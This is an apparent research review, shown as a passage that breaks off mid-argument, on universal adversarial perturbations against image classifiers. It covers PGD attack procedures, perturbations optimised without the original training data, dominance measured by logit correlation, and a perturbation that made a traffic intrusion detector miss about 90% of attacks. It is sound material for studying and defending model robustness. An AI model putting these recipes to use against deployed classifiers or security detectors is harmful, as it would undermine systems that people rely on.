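# Universal adversarial perturbations: their robustness and their resistance to instance-specific perturbations

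## Universal and instance-specific perturbations, and what "robust" means for each

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research deals with image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "ostrich" or "sea lion". Shifting each pixel by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, is often enough to change the label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described this effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Their perturbations were instance-specific, meaning that they computed a separate one for each image. A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern, computed once, that changes the label of most images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found such patterns for all six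 networks they tried in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2017).

Researchers disagree about why one faint pattern can override so many different pictures. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, argue that the pattern has its own features, which are so strong that the picture beneath acts as noise. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, trace the patterns to brittle statistical cues and find the signal in them weak. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain the effect by the shape of the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images at which the label changes. The dispute bears on whether a universal perturbation still works when someone adds a second perturbation fitted to one particular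 image. The proposed answers depend heavily on the word "robust", which different groups use for different things.

### Bounds, targets and a worked case

An image is a vector $x$ of $d$ pixel values. The classifier $f$ maps it to a logit vector, which has one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A perturbation $\delta$ is another vector of $d$ values, and the classifier receives $x+\delta$. To keep the change small, researchers require $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ for a chosen norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so it allows large changes in a few places if the rest of the image changes very little.

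Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the limits at 10 for $\ell_\infty$ and 2,000 for $\ell_2$, on pixel values from 0 to 255. An average image in their data has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of about 250 and an $\ell_2$ norm of about 50,000, so each limit is roughly 4% of the corresponding norm. The limits are not interchangeable, because a pattern that changes every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 10 has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 3,900, nearly twice the $\ell_2$ limit.

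An untargeted attack succeeds if the predicted label changes to any other label. Its usual score is the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes. A targeted attack has to produce one chosen label, so it is usually scored by the attack success rate, the share of images that get that label. The two scores can differ widely for the same perturbation. Zhang and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for AlexNet, an early image network, with "sea lion" as the target. It had a fooling ratio of 90.5% and an attack success rate of 49.4%.

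Szegedy and colleagues chose a target label $l$ for each image $x$ and looked for the shortest vector $r$ that made the network assign $l$ to $x+r$, with all pixels still in the valid range. They found one for every image they tried, on every network. Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while fitted perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

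Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), attribute the difference to near-linear behaviour in high dimensions. Tanay and Griffin restate the argument in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). If a model computes a weighted sum $w\cdot x$, a perturbation $\eta$ shifts that sum by $w\cdot\eta$, and under an $\ell_\infty$ bound of $\varepsilon$ the largest shift comes from $\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$.

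Suppose a linear model takes 10,000 pixels, with weights of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, and the perturbation can change each pixel by at most 0.01. The fitted pattern moves the score by $10{,}000\times 0.1\times 0.01 = 10$. A pattern of the same size with random signs moves it by only about 0.1, because its effects mostly cancel. If a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog", and cats score between 2 and 6 and dogs between $-6$ and $-2$, the fitted pattern makes the model classify every dog as a cat. Because $\eta$ does not depend on $x$, the best instance-specific perturbation towards a class in a linear model is also universal.

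Deep networks are not linear, so the linear explanation is incomplete. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers are no more robust. In a deep network, the best direction to perturb changes from image to image, so it is unclear whether a single perturbation can work on all of them.

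### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to compute a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Its forerunner, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for many small steps in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For an untargeted attack under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, the procedure is as follows.

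1. Start from a random point within the bound around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The loss is a number that rises as the network's output moves away from the correct label, and the gradient tells how it responds to a small change in each pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, multiply by a small step size $\alpha$, and add the result to the current image.
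4. Project back: clip every pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $k$ counting the steps,

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}),y))\big).$$

A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target label and steps in the direction that lowers the loss. Under an $\ell_2$ bound, the attacker scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign, and shrinks the perturbation whenever it exceeds the bound. The safeguards in steps 4 and 5 (keeping pixels in the valid range and choosing the best perturbation found) follow the version in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024).

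PGD is not proven to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The peaks lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees, so one image has many different perturbations of about equal strength. They conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do significantly better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

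### One image or all of them

Park and colleagues use PGD for both kinds of perturbation, which makes the comparison clean. For a target label $t$, the instance-specific problem is

$$\delta_x=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),t\big),$$

solved afresh for each $x$. The universal problem is

$$\delta=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[L\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)\big],$$

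solved once, where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of images. The loss, the bound and the network are the same. The only addition is the average over images, which forces one vector to serve them all. In practice nobody can average over every possible image, so the attacker optimises over a sample, the base set. With a base set of a single image the second problem turns into the first.

For untargeted attacks the minimum becomes a maximum and the true label $y$ replaces $t$. An inequality then follows directly:

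$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

On the left, each image gets its own best perturbation, while on the right, all images share one. Ideal instance-specific perturbations therefore do at least as much damage as a universal one under equal bounds. A universal perturbation is convenient for an attacker because it needs no further computation or access to the model when a new image arrives.

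One solves the universal problem by averaging the gradients with respect to $\delta$ over a small batch of images, updating $\delta$, projecting it back onto the allowed set, and repeating with the next batch. Pixel changes that help the attack on one image but hurt it on another tend to cancel in the average, while changes that help on most images accumulate. According to *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), this mini-batch training has become the common approach.

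### The discovery of universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an older procedure. They asked for a vector $v$ that satisfies two constraints, a size limit $\|v\|_p\le\xi$ and a minimum success rate, with $\hat k$ for the predicted label:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\ne \hat k(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the tolerated share of failures, and $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images. Their algorithm builds a universal perturbation $v$ by adding up instance-specific ones. It starts from $v=0$ and goes through the base set one image at a time. If $v$ doesn't already change the image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra vector that moves the image across the decision boundary, adds that vector to $v$, and projects the sum back inside the size limit. After later additions, $v$ may no longer change the labels of earlier images, so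 the algorithm passes over the base set several times until it reaches the target success rate.

They used a base set of 10,000 training images, about ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and tested the resulting perturbations on 50,000 other images. The two middle columns below give their fooling ratios. The last column gives the ratios that Zhang and colleagues later reached with batch-wise gradient optimisation.

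| Network | 2016, $\ell_2\le 2000$ | 2016, $\ell_\infty\le 10$ | 2020, $\ell_\infty\le 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet / AlexNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | – |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 94.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 95.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 90.1% |

The comparison across years is slightly inexact. Zhang and colleagues list the CaffeNet figure under AlexNet, a similar network, and they describe their ratio as the share of misclassified images, which would also count images the network gets wrong without any perturbation. These differences could account for a gap of a few points, but they are unlikely to explain the 16 or 17 points on the two larger VGG networks, where the early algorithm evidently fooled the network on considerably fewer images than was possible.

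On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 2,000 changed the label of 85% of images, while random vectors of the same length changed only 10%, so chance does not explain the effect. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the test images. One network has many such perturbations. Five that the algorithm produced from different orderings of the same images were nearly perpendicular, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1.

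Although these perturbations were not designed to produce any particular label, most of the altered images were classified into a few "dominant" classes. Park and colleagues therefore expect untargeted universal perturbations to behave much like targeted ones.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Why should a network respond so strongly to something that people cannot see? The answer of Ilyas and colleagues is that faint patterns in natural images do predict the label, and that training rewards a network for using anything that predicts. They define a feature as any function $g$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

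$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[y\cdot g(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation of each image, where $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y\cdot g(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$. The cat-and-dog score from above is an example. With cats labelled $+1$, the score averages 4 in favour of the right class, so it is useful. An adversary can shift it by 10, which leaves an average of $-6$, in favour of the wrong class. Rescaling the score to variance one changes the size of these numbers but not their signs. Because the infimum is inside the average, the perturbation is fitted to each image separately. A feature could therefore withstand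 every universal perturbation and still count as non-robust.

To show that real data contain non-robust features and that these features matter for classification, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with wrong labels. They took a normally trained network and drew a random target class $t$ for each training image. They used 100 steps of PGD to find a small $\ell_2$ perturbation that made the network output $t$, then stored the altered image under the label $t$. To a person, the images look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "ship" or a frog labelled "truck". They then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

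On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, the new network classified 63.3% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. The CIFAR-10 figure is easier to compare with chance because the nine ImageNet classes differ greatly in breadth (the dog class covers 118 of the 203 original classes).

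One objection is that the new network might learn from robust features, because a small perturbation can shift them slightly towards $t$ even though it cannot overturn them. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it yields a small amount of test accuracy. A harder version of the experiment answers this objection better. It uses the next class in the list after the true one as the target, so that visible features consistently point to the wrong answer. A network that learned mainly from those features would do worse than chance on the real test set. Accuracy was 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet.

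Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network (one trained on perturbed images with correct labels) still predicted the class. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy without an attack and 48.2% under an attack with an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. Much of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data rather than the training method.

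Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that their account is complete. They acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that exploit no non-robust features, and that their formal definition is looser than the intuition behind it. Rival explanations continue to appear, including the one in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Ilyas and colleagues discuss universal perturbations only in an appendix, where they remark that such patterns fit naturally into their framework as non-robust features. Their experiment used only instance-specific perturbations. Park and colleagues repeated it with universal ones and got a much weaker result.

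### Three meanings of "robust"

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature robust if it stays correlated with the correct label, on average, under any allowed perturbation. This definition makes it awkward to call universal perturbations robust features. They obey the same kind of size limit as other perturbations, and no perturbation within that limit can turn a robust feature against its label on average. Apart from some leakage, the features a universal perturbation exploits must therefore be non-robust in this sense, however reliably the perturbation works.

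Zhang and colleagues use "robust" to mean independent of the image. They describe universal perturbations as strong features, "robust to the influence of images", because the pattern pushes the network's output in much the same direction whichever image it is added to. This sense of the word doesn't involve correct labels, so a pattern's effect can be completely independent of the image even if the pattern exploits a brittle cue.

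Elsewhere, "robust" means that a perturbation still works after some further change to the image. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) uses the word for patterns that still work after the image is transformed. Resistance is also robustness in this sense, since it is the degree to which a universal perturbation still works after someone has added an instance-specific one.

In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* (AAAI 2022), Li, Yang and colleagues shift between meanings of "robust" within a page. They call instance-specific perturbations "non-robust" and universal ones "robust", citing both Ilyas and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, and then find it "reasonable to assume" that a robust, dominant universal perturbation resists instance-specific ones. Each step sounds like a restatement of the one before, but the last is a new empirical claim.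 The later *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* likewise calls the resulting perturbation "more robust" because it strengthens the dominant effect.

A test by Park and colleagues shows that, in real networks, a perturbation can be robust in one sense and not in another. They computed both kinds of perturbation on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, shifted each one horizontally or vertically, and added it back to the images. The success rate of instance-specific perturbations fell to 10%, which is chance, once the shift exceeded eight pixels. Universal perturbations stayed clearly above chance. They therefore survive translation, at least partly, and work across many images, but they are still small perturbations that exploit non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues.

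Unlike translation, a second perturbation can be designed to undo the universal pattern's effect. In the cat-and-dog model, the universal pattern adds 10 to every score, regardless of the image. Adding random noise of the same size moves the score by only about 0.1, so every dog is still classified as a cat. A counter-perturbation, which pushes the prediction back towards the correct label, can subtract the full 10 under the same bound, so every dog is classified as a dog again. With half the bound, it subtracts 5 and recovers only the dogs that originally scored below $-5$. The universal pattern is the same in all three cases, so whether it counts as robust depends on the size of the second perturbation and what it was designed to do.

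## The case that universal perturbations are dominant features

Zhang and colleagues claim that the image acts as noise to a universal perturbation, which reverses the usual view that the perturbation is the noise. In a short workshop version, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present the claim as an extension of the work of Ilyas and colleagues.

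### Correlation between logit vectors

Their method runs the network three times: on the image $x$, on the perturbation $\delta$ by itself, and on the sum $x+\delta$. Each run produces a logit vector, of which most analyses use only the highest entry. Zhang and colleagues treat the whole vector, which has 1,000 entries for an ImageNet classifier, as a description of the features the network has detected. They then measure how closely the vector for the sum follows each of the other two, using the Pearson correlation coefficient. For vectors $u$ and $v$ with $K$ entries and means $\bar u$ and $\bar v$, it is

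$$r(u,v)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}(u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{K}(u_i-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{K}(v_i-\bar v)^2}}.$$

The coefficient is 1 if the entries of the two vectors rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and $-1$ if one vector's entries fall in exact proportion as the other's rise. The perturbation is dominant if $r(L_\delta,L_{x+\delta})$ is greater than $r(L_x,L_{x+\delta})$, where $L$ is the logit vector for the input in its subscript.

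Take a classifier with four classes and these invented logits:

| Input | Parrot | Dog | Bus | Sea lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 6 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Perturbation alone | 0 | −3 | −3 | 6 |
| Image plus perturbation | 1 | −2 | −5 | 6 |

Every row has a mean of zero, so the coefficient is the dot product of two rows divided by the product of their lengths. For the perturbation and the sum, the dot product is $0+6+15+36=57$ and the lengths are $\sqrt{54}$ and $\sqrt{66}$, which gives 0.95. For the image and the sum, the coefficient is $14/(\sqrt{56}\sqrt{66})$, or 0.23. The perturbation is therefore dominant, and the classifier predicts "sea lion", as it does for the perturbation alone.

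Zhang and colleagues tested whether the input with the higher correlation determines the label. They added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 random pairs of ordinary ImageNet photographs and ran VGG19 on the sums. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time that photograph was the one with the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs, the sum got a label that neither photograph had.

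| Outcome for the summed photographs | Pairs | Higher correlation (mean) | Lower correlation (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of one photograph kept | 445 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Neither label kept | 555 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The 96% is far above the 50% expected from guessing, but it applies only to pairs in which one of the labels survived. Even in the second group, one photograph correlated with the sum much more than the other on average. Always predicting the label of the more strongly correlated photograph would have been right for about 43% of all 1,000 pairs.

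Correlation over 1,000 logits is a loose guide to the label also because it measures similarity across all the logits, so it can stay high when the label changes. Suppose the logits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and the two highest are 15 and 10. Swapping those two changes the predicted label, yet the correlation between the old and new vectors is 0.997.

### Noise, universal perturbations and instance-specific ones

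For their main results, Zhang and colleagues added different perturbations to a single photograph and ran VGG19 on each version. With baseline Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the logits still had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the clean photograph. This noise is considerably larger than a universal perturbation, which can change a pixel by at most 10 levels out of 255, or about 0.04 on the same scale.

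*Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) reports the values below for one further photograph on each of three networks. The first number in each cell is the sum's correlation with the photograph alone, and the second is the sum's correlation with the noise or perturbation alone. The target was "sea lion" for the first two networks and "fig" for AlexNet.

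| Added to the photograph | VGG19, lorikeet | ResNet-152, space shuttle | AlexNet, water tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Targeted universal | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Untargeted universal | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Targeted instance-specific | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Untargeted instance-specific | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

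The argument rests mainly on the first two rows. The output correlates mainly with the photograph when noise is added, but with the perturbation when a targeted universal perturbation is added. In the latter case, the photograph's correlation with the output is about as low as that of noise, or lower. All three networks predicted the target class with at least 99.99% confidence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the perturbation contains features of its own and that the image behaves like noise relative to it.

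Untargeted universal perturbations are also dominant in all three cases, but less so, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The networks gave the new labels only 6% to 16% confidence, compared with almost 100% for targeted perturbations. On AlexNet, the untargeted perturbation's correlation was 0.62, only slightly higher than the 0.56 for plain noise. The evidence of dominance there is mostly that the photograph's correlation fell from 0.92 with noise to 0.25 with the perturbation.

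By contrast, the network's output for an untargeted instance-specific perturbation alone has almost no correlation with the final output, yet these perturbations changed the label every time. The lorikeet became a macaw, the space shuttle an airliner and the water tower a beacon. These classes are related, so changing the label only requires reordering a few high logits while the rest of the profile stays the same, much as in the swapping example. A high correlation with the photograph therefore doesn't mean that the photograph determined the label. Targeted instance-specific perturbations are less like noise. They reduced the photograph's correlation to between 0.42 and 0.69, and on AlexNet the photograph's and the perturbation's correlations are nearly equal.

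Zhang and colleagues explain that an instance-specific perturbation forms features only in combination with its image. They concede that this violates the method's assumption that the two inputs are independent. The isolated perturbation's low correlation is therefore weak evidence that it contains no features, because they may appear only when the image is present. The low correlation also does not contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who trained their networks on images with perturbations added, never on perturbations alone.

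A universal perturbation on its own is unlike anything in the network's training data, since it is nearly uniform and has some negative pixel values, which no photograph has. Its logits might therefore be a poor guide to its effect when added to a photograph. This is less of a concern for targeted universal perturbations, because their logits have a correlation of about 0.9 with the logits for the perturbation plus a photograph. That correlation would be hard to explain if the logits for the isolated perturbation were arbitrary.

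The small number of photographs is a bigger weakness. Zhang and colleagues average correlations over 1,000 pairs of photographs but give no comparable average for perturbations. Their public code, *uap virtual data.pytorch*, includes a notebook for the correlation analysis, so this average would be easy to compute.

They do examine one failure, a photograph of a pineapple that VGG19 still labelled "pineapple" after they added the targeted universal perturbation. The photograph had a correlation of 0.85 and the perturbation 0.28. They infer that images with very dominant features can withstand universal perturbations, and point out that the pineapple also prevailed over a photograph of a jeep. However, the lorikeet and the space shuttle also prevailed over other photographs (of a macaque and a bee, respectively), and the universal perturbations still overrode them. VGG19 was also as confident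 about the clean lorikeet as about the clean pineapple (100.00% for each). The correlation shows which input prevailed, but nothing in these examples would have let anyone predict this.

### Targeted perturbations from unrelated photographs

If images are just noise to the pattern, it should matter little which images an attacker uses to compute it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the ImageNet training images with proxy images from two object-detection datasets, COCO and Pascal VOC, and a scene dataset, Places365. They say nobody had previously produced a targeted universal perturbation without the original training data.

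They optimised each perturbation with mini-batches of 32 images over 1,000 steps, under the usual limit of 10 brightness levels. With $C_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $t$ for the target, the loss for one image is

$$\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} C_i(x+\delta)-C_t(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

The loss falls as the target logit rises relative to the highest other logit, and stops falling once the target leads by the margin $\kappa$, which Zhang and colleagues set to 10. Once a perturbed image reaches that margin, it no longer influences the optimisation. They also let the gradient pass only through the target logit, so the optimisation has to add evidence for the target class rather than suppress the other classes. The loss never uses the image's true label, so the photographs can come from any source.

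The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet test images, averaged over eight target classes.

| Base set | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6% | 59.9% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 66.3% |
| COCO | 47.2% | 59.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| Pascal VOC | 46.9% | 58.9% | 74.7% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Places365 | 42.6% | 60.0% | 73.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

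Using proxy images lowered the success rate by at most a few points in most cases. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, perturbations from COCO did slightly better on one network than those from the original data (73.2% against 70.3% on ResNet-20). These figures are averages, and the drop was much larger for some targets. For "fig" on VGG-19, the success rate was 74.4% with ImageNet images and 24.3% with Places365.

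These results would make sense if images acted as noise relative to the pattern, but also if natural photographs had enough in common that an average over holiday scenes resembled an average over ImageNet. Two further tests in the supplement help distinguish these explanations.

One test varied the size of the base set for VGG-16:

| Images in the base set | Success rate, ImageNet | Success rate, Places365 |
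|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| All | 82.6% | 83.5% |

As Zhang and colleagues say, the source of the images no longer matters when there are 1,000 of them. With ten, the attack either usually works or almost never does, depending on the source. The content of the images therefore affects the pattern, at least until there are enough images to average it out.

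In the other test, they replaced the photographs with plain white images. The resulting perturbation for VGG-19 had visible patterns similar to the others, and when they fed it in alone, "sea lion" was again the highest logit. But on real photographs, it produced "sea lion" in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 72.3% for a perturbation made with COCO. A perturbation made with Gaussian noise backgrounds had a success rate of 0.0%, and the network classified it as "zebra" when it was fed in alone.

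The white-image result limits the claim considerably. The pattern had the features of the target class, independently of any image, but it failed when added to a photograph. Features that withstand photographs appear only when the attacker optimises the pattern on photographs. Zhang and colleagues also explain that the pattern is not robust to images because they optimised it without any. They take the result as a reason to use proxy photographs, but it also means that photographs are not interchangeable with just any noise.

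### Patterns optimised to be dominant

Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, turned dominance from something to measure into the goal of the optimisation. They define a dominant pattern as a small perturbation for which

$$f(x+\delta)=f(\delta)\quad\text{for every image }x,$$

where $f$ is the network's output vector. An ordinary robust network should give the same output for an image with or without a perturbation. Here the roles are reversed, and the output should be the same with or without the image. No real pattern meets the condition exactly, so Ye and colleagues maximise the average cosine similarity between the two output vectors. This is nearly the same quantity as the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine similarity after one subtracts each vector's mean. The attacker chooses no target class and needs no labels.

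They report a dominance ratio, the share of perturbed images that the network assigns to the same class as the pattern alone. On 10,000 ImageNet test images, VGG-19 classified the pattern as "common iguana" and assigned 92.9% of the perturbed images to that class. The ratio was 84.1% for VGG-16 ("sock"), 84.4% for ResNet-152 ("theater curtain") and 77.5% for DenseNet-121 ("carton"). This test used far more images than the correlation analysis, which relied on single photographs, and the results show that such patterns exist for several networks. The ratio depended heavily on the similarity measure, and minimising the Euclidean distance between the vectors gave only 30.4% on VGG-19.

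Ye and colleagues' results only partly support their description of dominant patterns as properties of the network that do not depend on data. With COCO images as the base set, the ratios were similar, but VGG-16's pattern changed from "sock" to "church" and DenseNet-121's from "carton" to "theater curtain". With 4,000 computer-generated images from only four classes, the ratio for DenseNet-121 fell to 28.1%, although the pattern still changed the labels of 80.6% of images. So a universal perturbation can fool a network on most images without being dominant in this sense.

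Their comparison of existing methods on VGG-19 supports the same point more strongly. The second column below gives the fooling ratio, and the third gives the share of perturbed images assigned to the most common class. GAP and NAG both generate perturbations with an additional neural network.

| Method | Fooling ratio | Share of most common class |
|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 77.8% | 15.7% |
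| GAP | 80.1% | 8.1% |
| NAG | 83.8% | 1.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | 97.5% | 92.9% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that dominant patterns can serve as universal perturbations but that universal perturbations are generally not dominant patterns. The share of images assigned to the most common class is not a correlation between logits, and a pattern could in principle dominate the logits while the top class varies. But NAG's perturbations spread the images across so many classes that it is hard to see how they could be imposing the features of one particular class. Strong dominance seems to result from how Zhang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues optimise their patterns, and cannot be the general reason why universal perturbations work.

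A dominant pattern can still influence a network's predictions after the network is retrained for a new task. Ye and colleagues froze VGG-19's convolutional layers, which extract the features, and retrained only the final layers to classify CIFAR-10 images. The new classifier was 87.0% accurate, but when they added the old ImageNet pattern, it labeled 99.99% of images "frog". A later paper, *FG-UAP* (2022), also reports that, for every network tested, the most common label for perturbed images was the label the network gave the perturbation alone.

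### Intrusion detectors and image-text models

In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group, extended the correlation analysis beyond ImageNet classifiers to a network that classifies internet traffic as benign or as an attack. As they raised the size limit of an ordinary universal perturbation, its correlation with the final output and its fooling rate both rose, while the correlation of the clean input fell. That alone is weak evidence, because a larger perturbation would be expected to increase both. As a better test, they then created a perturbation by maximising the correlation directly. At the largest limit, the new perturbation had a correlation of about 0.82 and made the detector miss around 90% of attacks, compared with about 0.6 and 40% for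 the ordinary one.

Two details make this result hard to interpret. The paper describes the values it correlates both as logits and as activations of the last hidden layer, which has 64 units. If they are logits, there are only two of them, because the detector has two classes. The Pearson coefficient can then only be 1 or $-1$ (unless both logits are equal), so it would contain no more information than the predicted label. The instance-specific attacks also did much worse than the new perturbation, staying at around 40%. The best possible instance-specific attacks would have done at least as well as the universal perturbation, so the ones tested must have been far from optimal.

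*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that untargeted universal perturbations computed on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often resemble buildings to a human viewer, yet CLIP's image encoders associate them with unrelated concepts, such as things to do with cheese. The patterns evidently carry some meaning for the model by themselves, as the dominance account suggests, but people can't reliably tell that meaning from their appearance. The argument therefore doesn't need the sea-lion shapes visible in some ImageNet perturbations, and they add little to it. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) cites the dominance finding to explain why uncertainty falls in a network's hidden layers when such a pattern is present.

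A year after the correlation paper, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) attributed the success of universal perturbations to networks' high sensitivity to high-frequency content, meaning rapid changes in brightness or colour from one pixel to the next. This is compatible with the dominance account, which describes how the perturbation affects the output but doesn't explain why a pattern that people can hardly see has such a strong effect. Sensitivity to high frequencies would be one reason for this.

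### Dominance over images is not resistance

A universal perturbation that overrides almost any photograph may still fail to override a small instance-specific perturbation designed to counteract it. The instance-specific perturbation changes the input far less than swapping one photograph for another, which might suggest that the universal perturbation would override it too, but the photographs aren't chosen to counteract the universal perturbation.

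In the four-class example, the logits with the universal perturbation were 1 for "parrot" and 6 for "sea lion". Suppose a counter-perturbation raises the "parrot" logit by 3, lowers the "sea lion" logit by 3, and leaves the other two unchanged. The logits become $(4,-2,-5,3)$, and the classifier correctly predicts "parrot". These logits have a correlation of 0.72 with those for the universal perturbation alone and 0.69 with those for the image alone. By the definition of dominance, the universal perturbation still dominates the output, although it no longer determines the label. With 1,000 classes, the label could change back with an even smaller effect on the correlation.

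The failure of the white-image perturbation on photographs is also a reason not to assume that robustness carries over to a new kind of disturbance. Perturbations optimised on photographs withstand photographs, but this does not establish whether they also withstand a second perturbation, computed with or without knowledge of the first. The correlation experiments by Zhang and colleagues do not test this, because none of them adds a second perturbation to an image that already carries a universal one.

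## The claim that universal perturbations resist instance-specific ones

Li and colleagues expect a robust, dominant universal perturbation to withstand instance-specific ones, and they designed an optimisation method around that expectation. The method, released as AT-UAP, adds an instance-specific perturbation to every training image before it updates the universal one. On five ImageNet networks, the resulting universal perturbations had higher average fooling ratios than those of earlier methods. But all of these ratios are for ordinary images, so they do not directly measure resistance to instance-specific perturbations.

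### The argument step by step

The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Both kinds of perturbation consist of features that the network responds to. Instance-specific perturbations are non-robust and less dominant, while universal ones are robust and more dominant.
2. Non-robust features are brittle, and opposing non-robust features easily destroy them.
3. Robust features do not have this weakness.
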